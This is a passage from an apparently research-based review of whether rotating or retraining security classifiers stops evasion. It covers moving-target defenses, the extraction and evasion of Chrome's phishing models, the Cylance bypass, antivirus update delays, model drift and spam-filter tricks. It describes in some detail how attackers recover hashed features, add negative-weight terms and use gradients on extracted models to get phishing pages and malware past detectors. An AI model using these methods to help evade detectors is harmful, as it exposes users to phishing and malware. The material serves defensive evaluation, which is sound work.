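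DeepMTD and MTDeep performed poorly throughout, and most of the moving defenses were no better than the single adversarially trained network. Morphence and StratDef resisted some attacks well. Morphence let through about 1% of the transferred Windows attacks but had a high false-alarm rate. StratDef stopped more than 99% of the transferred attacks on the newer Android data, and the query attack without training data succeeded against it only about 20% of the time on the older data. StratDef's designers ran the comparison, so its good results deserve some caution. Ryan and colleagues found that StratDef uses a single model more than 98% of the time in one of its most likely configurations.

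None of the attackers could read a model's weights, but they still defeated most defenses within about 100 to 150 queries. Morphence renews its pool of models after 1,000 queries, which leaves time for several successful attacks before the pool changes. Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker can estimate the number of queries between renewals by sending one input thousands of times and watching for the verdict to change. The attacker can then finish each attack before the next renewal.

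They also submitted each successful attack 100 times, and it worked every time against Morphence, DeepMTD and MTDeep. DeepMTD probably failed because it makes new models only when the system is idle, so it may never have renewed them during the tests. These results are therefore weak evidence of how many attacks survive a renewal, but they do show that a renewal rule can leave a system's models unchanged during an attack. Rashid and Such recommend renewing models on a schedule or at random instead of in response to users' activity. Ryan and colleagues also warn that, when renewal depends on a query budget, an attacker might flood the system with queries faster than it can generate new pools.

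MTDroid appeared in 2024, after this evaluation. According to Ryan and colleagues, it trains seven types of malware detector on different parts of the data. It retrains them all in the background after a series of queries or too many failures, mixing in newly received samples. These samples should help against concept drift, which none of the image systems address. They might also let an attacker influence the next models by submitting misleading programs.

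### A fixed pool and a partial attack

In *HybridMTD*, Tahayori, Saad and colleagues (2025) reported high accuracy without renewing models. HybridMTD trains ten neural networks and takes a majority vote of four, drawn at random for each input. Under one attack on MNIST, it classified 94.93% of the images correctly, compared with 0.26% for a single network. Its accuracy on the sentiment of Twitter posts was only 21% to 48% under four white-box attacks, because attacks crafted on some of the networks also fooled most of the others.

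These white-box attackers could read all ten networks, but they crafted each attack against only four. If they chose the four without knowing which networks would vote, fewer than one vote in eight would include three or more of the networks they had attacked. Tahayori and colleagues leave attacks on more than four networks to future work, but an attacker who extracts the software from a phone would have no reason to attack only four.

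### When every device has different models

If each phone generates models from its own random numbers, an attacker who extracts the models from one phone does not learn those on another. In the earlier timing formula, average attack success then stays at the survival rate s, no matter how quickly the attacker can unpack software. If a page evades the models on 17% of phones, 17% of its visitors would get no warning.

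Most of this benefit comes from the differences between phones, not from frequent renewal. A phisher usually cannot query a victim's phone or see which page got through, so changing that phone's models every night would add little benefit over changing them once after installation.

The benefit also depends on how different the models are. Attackers can run the same generation process, make thousands of models and craft one attack against all of them. This worked against Magika's secret byte positions. Song and colleagues' 2019 study used attacks that targeted only the factory model and made the smallest possible changes, so its low transfer rates may not hold against such an attacker. Morphence's 79% for CIFAR-10 also suggests that copies of one base model can remain very similar.

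The vendor would also give up some control, because it could not test every model before use, and a model that wrongly blocked a legitimate site might exist on only one phone. Song and colleagues suggest storing the random numbers used to generate each set of classifiers, at about 5.5 megabytes per hour for Sardino, so that investigators can recreate the set after an accident. Retraining on the phone would also require shipping the training data to it, which for a malware or phishing detector would give attackers what they need to train better substitute models.

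## Classifiers extracted from shipped products: Chrome's phishing detector and Cylance's antivirus

Google ships the same phishing classifier to every copy of Chrome and can replace it over the internet. Researchers have extracted versions of it several times since 2016, and one team followed its updates from 2019 to 2023. Their studies are the closest available record of how rotation works in practice against attackers who have a copy of the product.

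### The rules of the 2016 detector

Chrome first checks a page's address against a list of known phishing sites, then uses the classifier for pages not yet on the list. In 2016 the classifier was a logistic regression model with 2,130 scoring rules, built from features such as parts of the page's address, elements of its structure and words in its text.

Liang and colleagues located the scoring code in Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, and read the weights from the browser's memory. Google had hidden only the feature names, which the browser stored as hashes. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a name but practically impossible to reverse. Hashing gives little protection to guessable names, because an attacker can hash millions of guesses and look for matches.

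The code itself revealed 14 of the 1,009 different features, and guesses taken from web addresses, texts in seven languages and short combinations of letters revealed another 801. This was enough to recover 1,807 rules completely, or 84.8%, and 196 in part. The other 127 stayed secret. According to the paper, the decryption took about a dozen hours, but the times it gives for the separate runs add up to almost 26. Running some of them in parallel would have shortened the elapsed time.

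The attack then worked on all 100 phishing pages tested against the latest version of Chrome at the time. Liang and colleagues either added features with negative weights or removed features with positive ones. One imitation of a bank's login page originally scored 0.9986. Adding six terms lowered the score to 0.28, and changing four existing terms instead lowered it to 0.46, both below the threshold of 0.5.

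As a defense, Liang and colleagues proposed replacing the rules with a deep neural network. They expected its millions of weights to prevent an attacker from working out which changes to a page would lower the score.

### Attacks that do not need the weights

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, attacked the classifier in Chromium 72, a version more than three years newer. The classifier still had 2,130 rules and 995 hashed features, divided as before between those based on addresses and links and those based on text. The matching totals suggest that Google had changed the feature list little, if at all, though individual features may have differed. This time the researchers took their guesses from real phishing and legitimate sites and recovered 878 features in 12.3 hours.

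Google may have changed the weights many times in between. Lei and colleagues write that Google retrained the classifier daily, citing a 2010 paper by Google staff. They therefore designed one attack for an attacker who knows the rules but not the current weights, and another for an attacker who knows neither. Both attackers can still see the score the browser gives each altered page.

The classifier flagged 305 of 3,000 phishing sites, and all three attacks eventually worked on all 305. The table gives the ranges of the group averages. It leaves out one page with a score of almost 1, which needed more changes.

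| What the attacker used | Features changed per page | Time per page |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, weights and score | 1 to 1.7 | 0.03 to 0.09 seconds |
| Rules and score | 3.8 to 6.9 | 0.11 to 0.19 seconds |
| Score only | 1.8 to 7.5 | 0.21 to 0.29 seconds |

With the score alone, this first round of changes was not enough for seven pages. Each needed at least 543 more additions, which took up to another 0.3 seconds.

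The middle row matters most for rotation. New weights alter which changes to the page lower the score, but an attacker who already knows the rules can find those changes by trial and error. Reading the current weights saves the attacker a few changes and about a tenth of a second.

Lei and colleagues also tested their altered pages on TrafficLight, a phishing detector from the security company Bitdefender. TrafficLight had flagged 32 of the original pages. It still flagged all 32 when the attacker had used Chrome's weights, but only 16 when the attacker had used the rules and the score, and 6 when the attacker had used the score alone. The attack with full knowledge changed the pages as little as possible, while the less informed attacks made more changes and evaded TrafficLight more often. The sample is small, and TrafficLight is a different product, not a new version of Chrome's model.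 Still, a phisher who expects an update could reasonably make more changes than are needed to evade the current version.

Some of the classifier's weaknesses came from the choice of rules. Lei and colleagues found 73 rules whose features appeared in no other rule, and changing only those features fooled the classifier on all 305 pages. When they set the weights of these rules to zero, the classifier still correctly classified all 305 original phishing pages and 15,000 legitimate ones. Google could apparently have prevented this attack by removing those rules, with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas retraining with the same rules would have left the classifier vulnerable to it.

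In a separate test, removing another group of redundant rules raised the number of operations the score-only attack needed for the highest-scoring pages from about 1,330 to 3,015. At the speeds measured elsewhere in the study, that would still take less than a second.

### What Google changed between 2019 and 2023

In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024), Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues followed the detector from Chrome 79 to Chrome 108. During this period Google added a second classifier, based on a page's appearance. Chrome downloads both models and their thresholds separately from browser updates, so Google can replace a model without waiting for users to install a new version.

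The rule-based classifier had a fixed threshold of 0.5 until September 2020. Later versions downloaded a threshold of about 0.9, then 0.2, then 0.5 again. The range of scores changed along with the models, so a lower threshold did not necessarily make the detector stricter.

Pourmohamad and colleagues retested the rule-based classifier each time its model changed, running six tests between September 2019 and April 2023. If they noticed every change, Google replaced the model about once every eight or nine months. That is hard to reconcile with daily retraining, but Google may have retrained daily only on its servers, or it may have sent out small updates that the researchers missed. If releases are 260 days apart, an attacker who needs half a day to respond loses about 0.2% of the time between them.

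The study's headline detection rate of 14% needs some care, because its percentages do not all have the same base.

- In May 2020, Chrome classified only 66% of 300 known phishing sites. It flagged 14% of those, or about 9% of all 300.
- In a separate series of tests, with 100 new sites for each version, the rule-based classifier missed 96% of the sites in May 2020.
- The text says that accuracy in this series rose from "0.02%" to "0.14%" with the last model. These are almost certainly proportions, meaning 2% and 14%.

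The 305 detections among Lei and colleagues' 3,000 sites amount to 10%, close to the 9% in the first test. So the rule-based classifier probably caught about one phishing site in ten around 2020, and somewhat more by 2023. Most phishers didn't need adversarial examples to evade it, and even a perfect defense against such examples would have protected users only from the small share of phishing sites that the classifier could recognize.

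Chrome never classified 34% of the sites. In 37% of these cases, or about one in eight of all the sites visited, the browser failed to load the model. A newly trained model would not help in these cases unless the browser could load it. Other causes were trouble capturing or reloading the page (22%), failure to extract features from its structure (11%) and failure to load the scoring component (7%). The researchers could not explain the rest.

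Chrome also stops if it cannot extract a page's features within 500 milliseconds, and Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed that attackers can exploit this limit. Retraining would not fix that either, since the page never reaches the model. The limit keeps the check from slowing down browsing. Google keeps the models small and simple for the same reason, so it has less room to vary them between releases.

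When a local classifier flags a page, Chrome also reports it to Google, whose servers may add it to the blocklist that protects other users. To test this, the researchers set up harmless imitations of phishing sites, visited them with Chrome and did not report them in any other way. In May 2020, only one of 175 sites was on the blocklist within a week.

Google knew about the problem by February 2021, but a repeat test that July found no real improvement. By April 2023 the system worked much better, at least for ordinary login pages. Google blocklisted 57 of 105 such pages, after a median of 110 minutes. It had added the visual classifier by then, so new weights alone cannot explain the gain. Google blocklisted only 4 of 70 sites that hid their content from suspected crawlers, and none of the 70 that did not show a login form at first. A phisher who evades the local classifiers avoids both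 the warning and the report to Google.

### Extracting the image model

Miao and colleagues, including three members of the 2016 team, tested the kind of model that team had recommended. Chrome's visual classifier takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and passes it to a neural network with 55 hidden layers. The network gives one score for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing, which probably correspond to frequently imitated companies. If any of the 18 exceeds its threshold, Chrome treats the page as possible phishing.

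The model was about 3 megabytes. Miao and colleagues copied it from the browser's memory because an online update might have made the running model differ from the file on disk. They rebuilt it in a form that could compute gradients and checked that the copy classified 20 pages the same way as the original.

They collected 135 real phishing pages that the visual classifier flagged, imitating companies such as Microsoft, Netflix and PayPal. All 135 got past it after small changes to their appearance. Altering a page took 10.7 minutes on average on an ordinary laptop processor without a graphics card, so one laptop could process the whole set in about a day. More than 90% took less than half an hour, and the slowest took 88 minutes.

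The changes were also hard to see. In a test, 23 computer science students correctly pointed out altered areas on 34% of the altered pages, but also reported alterations on 33% of the unaltered ones. People who are not looking for alterations would probably notice even fewer.

Miao and colleagues ran the pages from a local server in a modified copy of Chromium, so they tested only the classifiers, not the blocklist or Google's own checks. The result is still clear evidence against the 2016 proposal, because an attacker who could compute gradients evaded a network with millions of weights without needing to understand it.

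The table collects the measured times for Chrome's two classifiers.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering 801 feature names | About 26 hours in total | Liang and colleagues |
| Recovering 878 feature names | 12.3 hours | Lei and colleagues |
| Altering one page to evade the rules | Usually less than 0.3 seconds | Lei and colleagues |
| Altering one page to evade the image model | 10.7 minutes on average | Miao and colleagues |

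These computing times exclude the work of finding the models in Chromium's millions of lines of code and writing the tools, which may well have taken weeks. But an attacker has to repeat that work only if Google changes how the browser stores or runs its models. Otherwise, re-attacking may take little more time or effort than altering a page.

### Why the 2016 technique still worked in 2023

The rule-based classifier also flagged 20 of the 135 pages. To get these pages past the classifier, Miao and colleagues used the technique from 2016 and added terms with negative weights. This worked on all 20, about seven years and several model and threshold changes after the original study.

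This result is the closest to a natural test of rotation, but it concerns the attackers' method rather than their old attacks. Miao and colleagues did not replay the 100 altered pages from 2016, so it is unknown how many would still evade detection. They also do not say whether they reused the terms recovered in 2016 or looked for new ones.

A technique can still work after the weights it was first used on are replaced, because the classifier still adds up weighted features and new weights only change how far each feature moves the total. The attacker can read the new weights from memory or watch the score.

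The list of decrypted names stays useful too, because the same name always has the same hash. Google could change the hashing method with every update, but an attacker who already knows 878 names could rehash them all almost instantly. The attacker would then have to guess only the names of features new to the model.

Many weights probably also keep the same sign after retraining. Training gives negative weights to words that are common on legitimate pages and rare on phishing pages. As long as legitimate pages keep using those words, a retrained model will tend to give them negative weights again, even if the exact values differ.

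An update is more likely to defeat an individual altered page than the technique itself. In the 2016 example, the six added terms lowered the bank page's sum from about 6.6 to −0.95, where anything below zero counts as legitimate. If an update weakened the combined effect of those terms by more than about an eighth and changed nothing else, Chrome would flag the page again. The version with four changed terms had a sum of −0.16, so an even smaller update might have led Chrome to flag it. The phisher could add a few more terms in response, or add them in advance as a safety margin.

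Adding words to a page was enough until Google introduced a classifier with a different kind of input, a tiny screenshot of the page. The other 115 pages in the 2023 test had already got past the rules, but adding words to them would not have reliably fooled this classifier. Attackers needed a new method, which took much more effort to develop than reading new weights, but once they had it they could use it on every page.

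### Retraining on the attack pages

Miao and colleagues recommend that Google regularly update its model weights through adversarial training instead of leaving them fixed for long periods. They base this on a small experiment in which they retrained the visual classifier on 50 of their altered pages, and it then caught all of the other 85.

The survival rate for those old attacks was zero, but with only 85 pages, the true rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 3.5%. The test was also easy, because the same method had produced all the pages and the researchers had made sure that every type of phishing page appeared in the training set. They do not report how many legitimate pages the retrained model flagged, so the gain may have come with more false alarms.

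The larger gap is that the researchers ran no new attack on the retrained model. In the *Mal-D2GAN* and Magika experiments, similar retraining failed once the attacker adapted. The retrained phishing classifier may be harder to attack than the original, but the experiment did not measure how much harder.

Suppose that no old attack survives an update, a script extracts the new model almost at once, and altering a page still takes 10.7 minutes and always works. The earlier timing formula then gives an average attack success of 99.9% with weekly updates and 99.3% with daily ones. To cut this to 50%, Google would have to replace the model every 21 minutes. If retraining made the attack ten times slower, success with daily updates would still be about 93%. Regular retraining therefore makes sense for removing old attacks, but these times give little reason to expect it to stop an attacker who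 repeats the attack after each update.

The researchers also tried two simple filters that smooth the screenshot before the network processes it. With filtering, the model caught 92 of the 135 altered pages, or 68%, without retraining. An attacker who extracts the software would also find the filters and could account for them.

Lei and colleagues proposed updating a list of examples instead of the model. Their defense, Pelican, compares the structure of each new page with that of recently detected phishing pages. It recognized all 915 altered versions of the 305 pages in their tests. But it depends on the detector having caught the original page first. If a phisher tests and alters the page on a private machine before publishing it, the defender has no original for comparison.

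### Chrome's detector since 2023

These evaluations end in April 2023, and Chrome has changed since then. In May 2025 Google announced that, for users who had turned on enhanced protection, Chrome would use Gemini Nano, a small on-device language model, to look for signs of technical-support scams. Chrome sends the model's output to Google's servers, which decide whether to show a warning. An attacker can still copy and study the local part of such a system, but doing so no longer reveals everything that determines the verdict.

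*PhishLang*, by Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, presented in February 2026, repeats the old 14% detection rate for Google's local detector. That rate comes from the earlier study by Pourmohamad and colleagues, so it does not show how well the detector performs in 2026.

PhishLang shows that a local classifier can do far better than that. This browser extension, built on the compact language model MobileBERT, reads the parts of a page's source code that matter most for phishing, such as forms, links and scripts. It detected 91.4% of new phishing sites, more than twice as many as the next-best tool in the comparison. In tests, the underlying model needed 74 megabytes of memory and 0.39 seconds per page.

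Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tested it against 16 kinds of evasion. They fixed some of the weaknesses they found by retraining on attack samples, and others by changing the program that selects which parts of the page the model reads. They also point out that detectors built on hand-picked features are slow to update, because developers have to design new features and collect new labelled data as phishing changes. That may help explain why Chrome's rules changed so little.

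### The Cylance bypass

Cylance sold an antivirus program that relied more on a machine-learning model on the user's computer than on lists of known malware. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had reverse-engineered the program and found that the model was much more likely to classify a file as safe if it resembled a particular video game. Adding text from the game to a malicious file, without changing what the file did, was often enough to get it classified as safe. According to Skylight Cyber, this worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

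The attack closely resembles the one on Chrome's rules, since both add harmless material that the model associates with legitimate files or pages. It was even easier to repeat, because the same addition worked on very different kinds of malware. After the first extraction, preparing another file took almost no time.

BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, disputed that the bypass was universal and said it affected only one of the product's protective components. It corrected the scoring on its own servers first and said computers would receive an automatic software update within days. Until they received it, customers who depended on the local model were still exposed to an attack that BlackBerry already knew how to stop.

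The correction also changed more than the model's weights. BlackBerry said that it had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. Retraining the model on the same features might have reduced its bias toward that one game, but an attacker could have searched the new version for another harmless program that it was biased toward.

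## Antivirus records: update frequency and the time before detection

Antivirus vendors have shipped updates several times a day for more than twenty years. Their records show how quickly a vendor can respond to a new threat, and what goes wrong when a detector changes often. Most of those updates contained signatures, not retrained models, so the records are only indirect evidence about frequently retraining and replacing classifiers.

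### Signatures, heuristics and models

A signature describes something that analysts have already found in malware. The simplest kind is a hash of a whole file, which matches only exact copies. Other signatures match a pattern of bytes or combine several conditions. For example, *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for the WannaCry ransomware that can match a file containing two particular strings of text.

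A heuristic is a rule based on features common in malware rather than specific to one known sample. Many malicious programs arrive encrypted and decrypt themselves when they run, so a heuristic may flag any program that does this. It can catch new malware, but some legitimate programs hide their code in the same way. *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues) describes how such false alarms pushed vendors toward machine learning. A machine-learning detector replaces fixed rules with learned weights for features such as how often certain processor instructions occur.

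Current products combine all of these methods. According to Yang and colleagues, signatures remain central and models complement them, because false alarms and changes in malware make it risky to rely mainly on models.

### From the first victim to protection

A new threat normally passes through these steps before a user has protection from it.

1. The malware reaches its first victim, and the antivirus program misses it. The zero-hour window opens.
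2. The vendor obtains a copy, for example from a customer or a sample-sharing service.
3. Analysts or automated tools decide that the file is malicious, then write a signature or add the file to a model's training data.
4. The vendor tests the change, especially for false alarms on legitimate software.
5. The vendor releases the update.
6. The user's device installs it, and the window closes for that user.

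The length of the window is therefore

zero-hour window = collection + analysis + testing + wait for release + adoption lag

More frequent releases shorten only the wait for release. If fixes are ready at random times, they wait half an update interval on average. Suppose collection, analysis and testing together take ten hours and the adoption lag is 12 hours. Moving from daily releases to one every four hours cuts the average wait from 12 hours to two, and the whole window from 34 hours to 24. Releasing an update every minute would save only about two hours more.

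### Measurements of the window

Marx's *Antivirus outbreak response testing and impact* describes tests by AV-Test, a German group that checked the servers of 24 vendors every five minutes in 2004. AV-Test published average response times for 23 products and four email worms. It measured the time from when the email security company MessageLabs first saw each worm to when a working update was ready to download, and recorded zero for products that recognized the worm without an update. The averages ranged from just under seven hours to almost 30 hours, with a median of about 12.

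Kaspersky had the most frequent schedule, with 20 updates a week, and the shortest average time before detection. Many large vendors scheduled only one or two updates a week. F-Secure, with one update a day, had the fourth-shortest time, at about nine hours. Vendors could also release emergency updates outside their schedules. Kaspersky also credited its many analysts, so the schedule alone may not explain its lead.

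These times exclude the adoption lag. Marx also found that the first update sometimes only partly detected a threat, and that some download servers received updates late or were unreachable.

Later studies mostly used VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines on each uploaded file. Botacin and colleagues collected malware between August 2017 and December 2018, selected the files that were new to VirusTotal and rescanned them daily for 30 days. Of the files that engines detected on the last day, fewer than half had triggered even one engine on the first day. For the worldwide collection, the share reached 55% within four days and about 65% on day 23, then rose to 100% by day 29.

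The final figure is 100% because the count leaves out files that no engine detected on the last day. The jump in the last week is harder to explain, since average detection rates in another of the study's comparisons rose by no more than about ten percentage points over the same 30 days. The delay on the first day is therefore more convincing than the claim that full protection took a month. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) makes the result sound worse than it was by citing the study as showing that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most threats. The worldwide share took 19 days to rise from 55% to 65%.

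Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, followed 1,500 malware samples for 90 days from November 2023. On average, about 64% of engines detected a sample at the first scan and almost 69% did after 30 days, with little change after that. Some engines still missed a sample months after others had caught it. People had submitted the samples to the sharing site MalwareBazaar between four and 11 days before the first scan, which gave vendors time to respond, so the results provide little evidence about the zero-hour window.

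Recent independent evidence is limited, and no recent independent study seems to have measured response times in hours, as AV-Test did. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a system that predicts which web domains are malicious, and compares its predictions with Google's Safe Browsing blocklist. Google had marked about 18% of the predicted domains on the first day and marked another 12% within two months. This delay is only a rough guide, because some of the domains may not have done any harm yet on the first day and some predictions may have been wrong. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware drawn from expert reports, includes samples of the Gigabud family that no engine flagged.

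VirusTotal's results can also differ from what users experience. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, found that its results for phishing sites could lag behind new scans and disagree with the vendors' own scanners. Even the best vendors missed 30% of the phishing sites used in the study. Botacin and colleagues checked their findings by running some of the products locally, and likewise found malicious web pages harder for antivirus engines to detect than malicious programs.

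### Release schedules and cloud checks

According to O'Reilly's *The Update System*, a chapter of a handbook on antivirus software, vendors release new signature files every couple of hours or at least once a day. The Chinese vendor Antiy (2023) reported 84 database updates in the first week of July 2023, about 12 a day, which added 63,160 detection rules. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't measure how many attacks the rules stopped.

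Microsoft updates the engine and platform of Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, once a month. It updates Defender's security intelligence, which includes signatures and other detection logic, much more often. Version numbers allow a rough estimate of the rate. The April 2026 engine came with security intelligence version 1.451.6.0, and the May engine with 1.453.4.0. By November 17, the version was 1.463.339.0. If the third number counts the builds in each series, Microsoft makes hundreds of builds a month, though it may not release them all.

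Winhelponline's *How to Change Microsoft Defender Definitions Update Frequency* reports that Microsoft releases new signatures every three to four hours, but that Windows Update installs them automatically only once a day. A device on that schedule would skip most releases.

None of these figures measures how often vendors replace their on-device models. A monthly engine update may include a new model, while a signature update can leave the model unchanged. Some detection software has also been updated less often than the signatures. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft's endpoint detection and response software, which watches business computers for signs of an attack, was updated through the monthly Windows updates until Microsoft began separating the two in late May 2026. Microsoft expected to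 finish the change by fall.

Cloud checks avoid much of this delay. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes a system that first runs small models and behavior checks on the device, and queries a server only in the relatively rare cases that require more information. Microsoft says the cloud service can deliver fixes within minutes, without waiting for the next update. Winhelponline repeats a Microsoft figure that 30% of the computers infected by new malware are infected within the first four hours. If that is right, a signature released after four hours would come too late for those computers. Both are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the second is secondhand.

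The cloud check also adds a second classifier, which an attacker who has extracted the local model can query but not copy. The vendor can correct this classifier without waiting for devices to install anything, as BlackBerry did when it fixed Cylance's scoring on its servers first. But the server can check only what the device sends it, and the device may send nothing if the local model classifies an adversarial example as harmless with high confidence.

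### Updates that stop detecting old malware

An update can also remove protection that users already had. In *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*, Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014) call it a regression when an engine misses a file that it detected the day before. They collected 2,185 malicious files with honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks, and submitted them to 46 engines on VirusTotal over 135 days in 2012 and 2013.

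Forty of the 46 engines regressed at least once. Half of the engines did so on 15 files or fewer, but one, MicroWorld-eScan, regressed 21,494 times across 2,023 files, repeatedly gaining and losing the same detections. Some engines with high overall detection rates also regressed regularly.

Frequent releases did not necessarily lead to regressions. VirusTotal recorded more than 200 versions each of Comodo, AntiVir, nProtect and TotalDefense, and none of them regressed. It recorded only one version of MicroWorld-eScan. Vendors number their versions differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a vendor can change a detector often without losing old detections.

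Gashi and colleagues suggest that some vendors deleted signatures that caused false alarms, or merged many specific rules into fewer general ones. For three engines, regressions correlated strongly with changes in the names the engine gave malware, which is consistent with vendors rewriting their rules. Gashi and colleagues recommend regression testing, in which the vendor checks before each release that the new version still catches what the old one caught. They couldn't see the vendors' procedures, so they couldn't confirm that poor testing caused the regressions.

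Regressions were also common in the later data. Botacin and colleagues found that for more than half of their Windows files, at least one engine stopped detecting the file at some point in 30 days, although detection had recovered for over 90% of those files by the end.

Some of these changes may never have reached users. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) scanned 14,423 files with 65 engines almost daily for more than a year and recorded 2.57 million changes of verdict, in both directions. About two-thirds of the changes coincided with an engine update, and another 15% occurred with no change in the engine's version or update date. The researchers traced some changes to VirusTotal running different versions of the same engine at once. But 68% of all the changes were part of brief reversals, in which a verdict changed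 and then changed back at the next scan.

Retrained models have the same problem. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) found that up to 3% to 6% of malware evaded an updated model after being caught by the previous version. This can happen even when average accuracy improves. The study's training method roughly halved the problem. *MADAR* (2025) describes how a model updated only with new samples can stop detecting older malware, which attackers can then bring back.

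Attackers can retry old malware after each release, just as they can retry failed adversarial examples. If a file had an independent 3% chance of slipping past each new version, it would have a 79% chance of getting past at least one of 52 weekly versions. These versions would share most of their training data, so their mistakes would overlap and the real figure would probably be lower. Still, a vendor that rotates models often should keep old malware in the training data and test every candidate on an archive of known threats and evasions. A staged rollout can catch some remaining faults, but users may not notice malware that the new model misses.

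### Why malware models need retraining anyway

Malware and legitimate software both change over time. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the resulting concept drift weakens detectors when nobody crafts attacks against a particular model. The study used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two detectors that use the same features, the linear model DREBIN and the neural network DeepDrebin.

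Many earlier studies mixed apps from all years and split them at random into training and test sets, so the detector could learn from malware that appeared after the apps it was supposed to detect. Time-aware evaluation prevents this with three rules.

- All training apps must be older than all test apps.
- The malicious and legitimate apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the model may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones.
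- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate apps. If 10% of the apps are malicious, 82% of its alarms are correct. If 90% are malicious, more than 99% are correct, although the detector is no better.

To summarize performance over time, Kan and colleagues calculate the area under the curve of monthly results:

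AUT = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁)/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of months and Pₖ is the detector's score in month k. If the score is F1, a perfect detector has an AUT of 1.

In the randomly mixed test, the two detectors had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. When trained only on apps from 2014, they had AUT scores of 0.50 and 0.49 over the next 48 months. Monthly retraining raised these to 0.79 and 0.82, but it required labelling every new app. The table shows the results when Kan and colleagues labelled only the apps the detector was least certain about. The last column is based on an estimate they cite that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand.

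| Share of new apps labelled each month | Total labels | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, DeepDrebin | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no retraining | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 25 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 252 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 629 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 2,519 |

The test period lasted only about 1,460 days, so a company of that size could not have labelled everything. It would not have needed to, since labelling 1% of the apps gave almost half of the possible gain. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports a similar result for Android and Windows malware, where retraining with 10% of the labels worked almost as well as retraining with all of them.

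Drift alone does not justify very frequent releases. Without retraining, DREBIN's average F1 score was 0.75 in the first three months, 0.74 in each of the next two quarters and 0.62 in the fourth. Kan and colleagues also found much less drift in Windows programs and PDF files. A Windows detector trained on three months of data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. A PDF detector reached 0.97, but over only ten weeks. Monthly or even quarterly retraining might deal with much of the drift in these datasets, but a vendor has far less time to respond to an attacker who can evade a new version in half a day.

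Slow labelling also limits how quickly retraining can help. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) argues that a fair test should use only labels that existed before the test files appeared, because later verdicts are more accurate. In one experiment reported by *Machine Learning (In) Security*, automatic drift detection helped a great deal if correct labels arrived immediately, but with a one-day delay, models that ignored drift did better overall. A vendor can retrain on existing data, but as the Android transfer experiments showed, many old attacks are likely to still work afterwards. If the vendor trains on newly found files instead, some of the labels will be wrong.

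### Known threats and unseen attacks

A vendor writes a signature update in response to a file it already has. It can check before release that the new rule catches the file, and after release the rule protects everyone the file has not yet reached. Vendors benefit from releasing updates quickly because malware often spreads to many victims in the same form.

Rotating models, by contrast, is meant to make attacks fail even if the vendor has never seen them. The vendor can test a new model against its own simulated attacks but cannot know how many of a real attacker's files will still get through. A new signature usually affects few files, whereas a new model can change the verdict on any file, so each new model needs broader testing. The antivirus record therefore shows that vendors can distribute detection updates several times a day, but it does not show that replacing models that often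 would stop targeted evasion.

Signatures don't stop an attacker who keeps adapting either. Someone with a copy of the scanner can alter a detected file and rescan it until the signature no longer matches. Yang and colleagues tested extra signatures as decoys, which raised the average number of scans needed to locate the important parts of a file to as much as 283 times the original number. This could lengthen the re-attack time without a new release, but their attacker could not read the signature database, and the owner of a device might be able to.

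Retraining on newly caught evasions is more like a signature update than rotation without such samples is. In the monthly Android experiment, retraining on fresh attack samples worked well against familiar methods. But a vendor first has to find real evasions, so users remain exposed during collection, analysis and testing, as they do with new malware. Collection may take longer than it does for new malware, since a successful evasion may go unreported.

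## Spam filtering records: how long evasion tricks last

Email providers can learn of a successful evasion sooner than antivirus vendors can, because spam that gets past a filter reaches a person who can report it. Archives of spam going back to 1998 also show what spammers did after filters began to detect a trick.

### How a filter scores words

Many spam filters use naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight according to how often it appears in each kind of mail:

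weight = ln(share of spam containing the word / share of legitimate mail containing it)

As in the earlier phishing example, the filter adds up the weights and compares the sum with a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another. The weights come from counts, so the filter can learn from new mail by updating them.

In this invented example, the filter was trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the threshold is 0. The example ignores a small adjustment that real filters make for the overall share of spam.

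| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Weight | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 200 | 10 | 3.00 | 3.31 |
| discount | 150 | 30 | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| meeting | 10 | 100 | −2.30 | 0.00 |
| attached | 40 | 200 | −1.61 | −0.45 |
| Thursday | 20 | 100 | −1.61 | 0.09 |

A message containing "pills" and "discount" scores 4.61, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds the other three words, which lowers the score to about −0.9, and the message reaches the inbox. Recipients then report 100 copies, and the provider adds them to the training data. The same message now scores 4.97, and the filter blocks it again.

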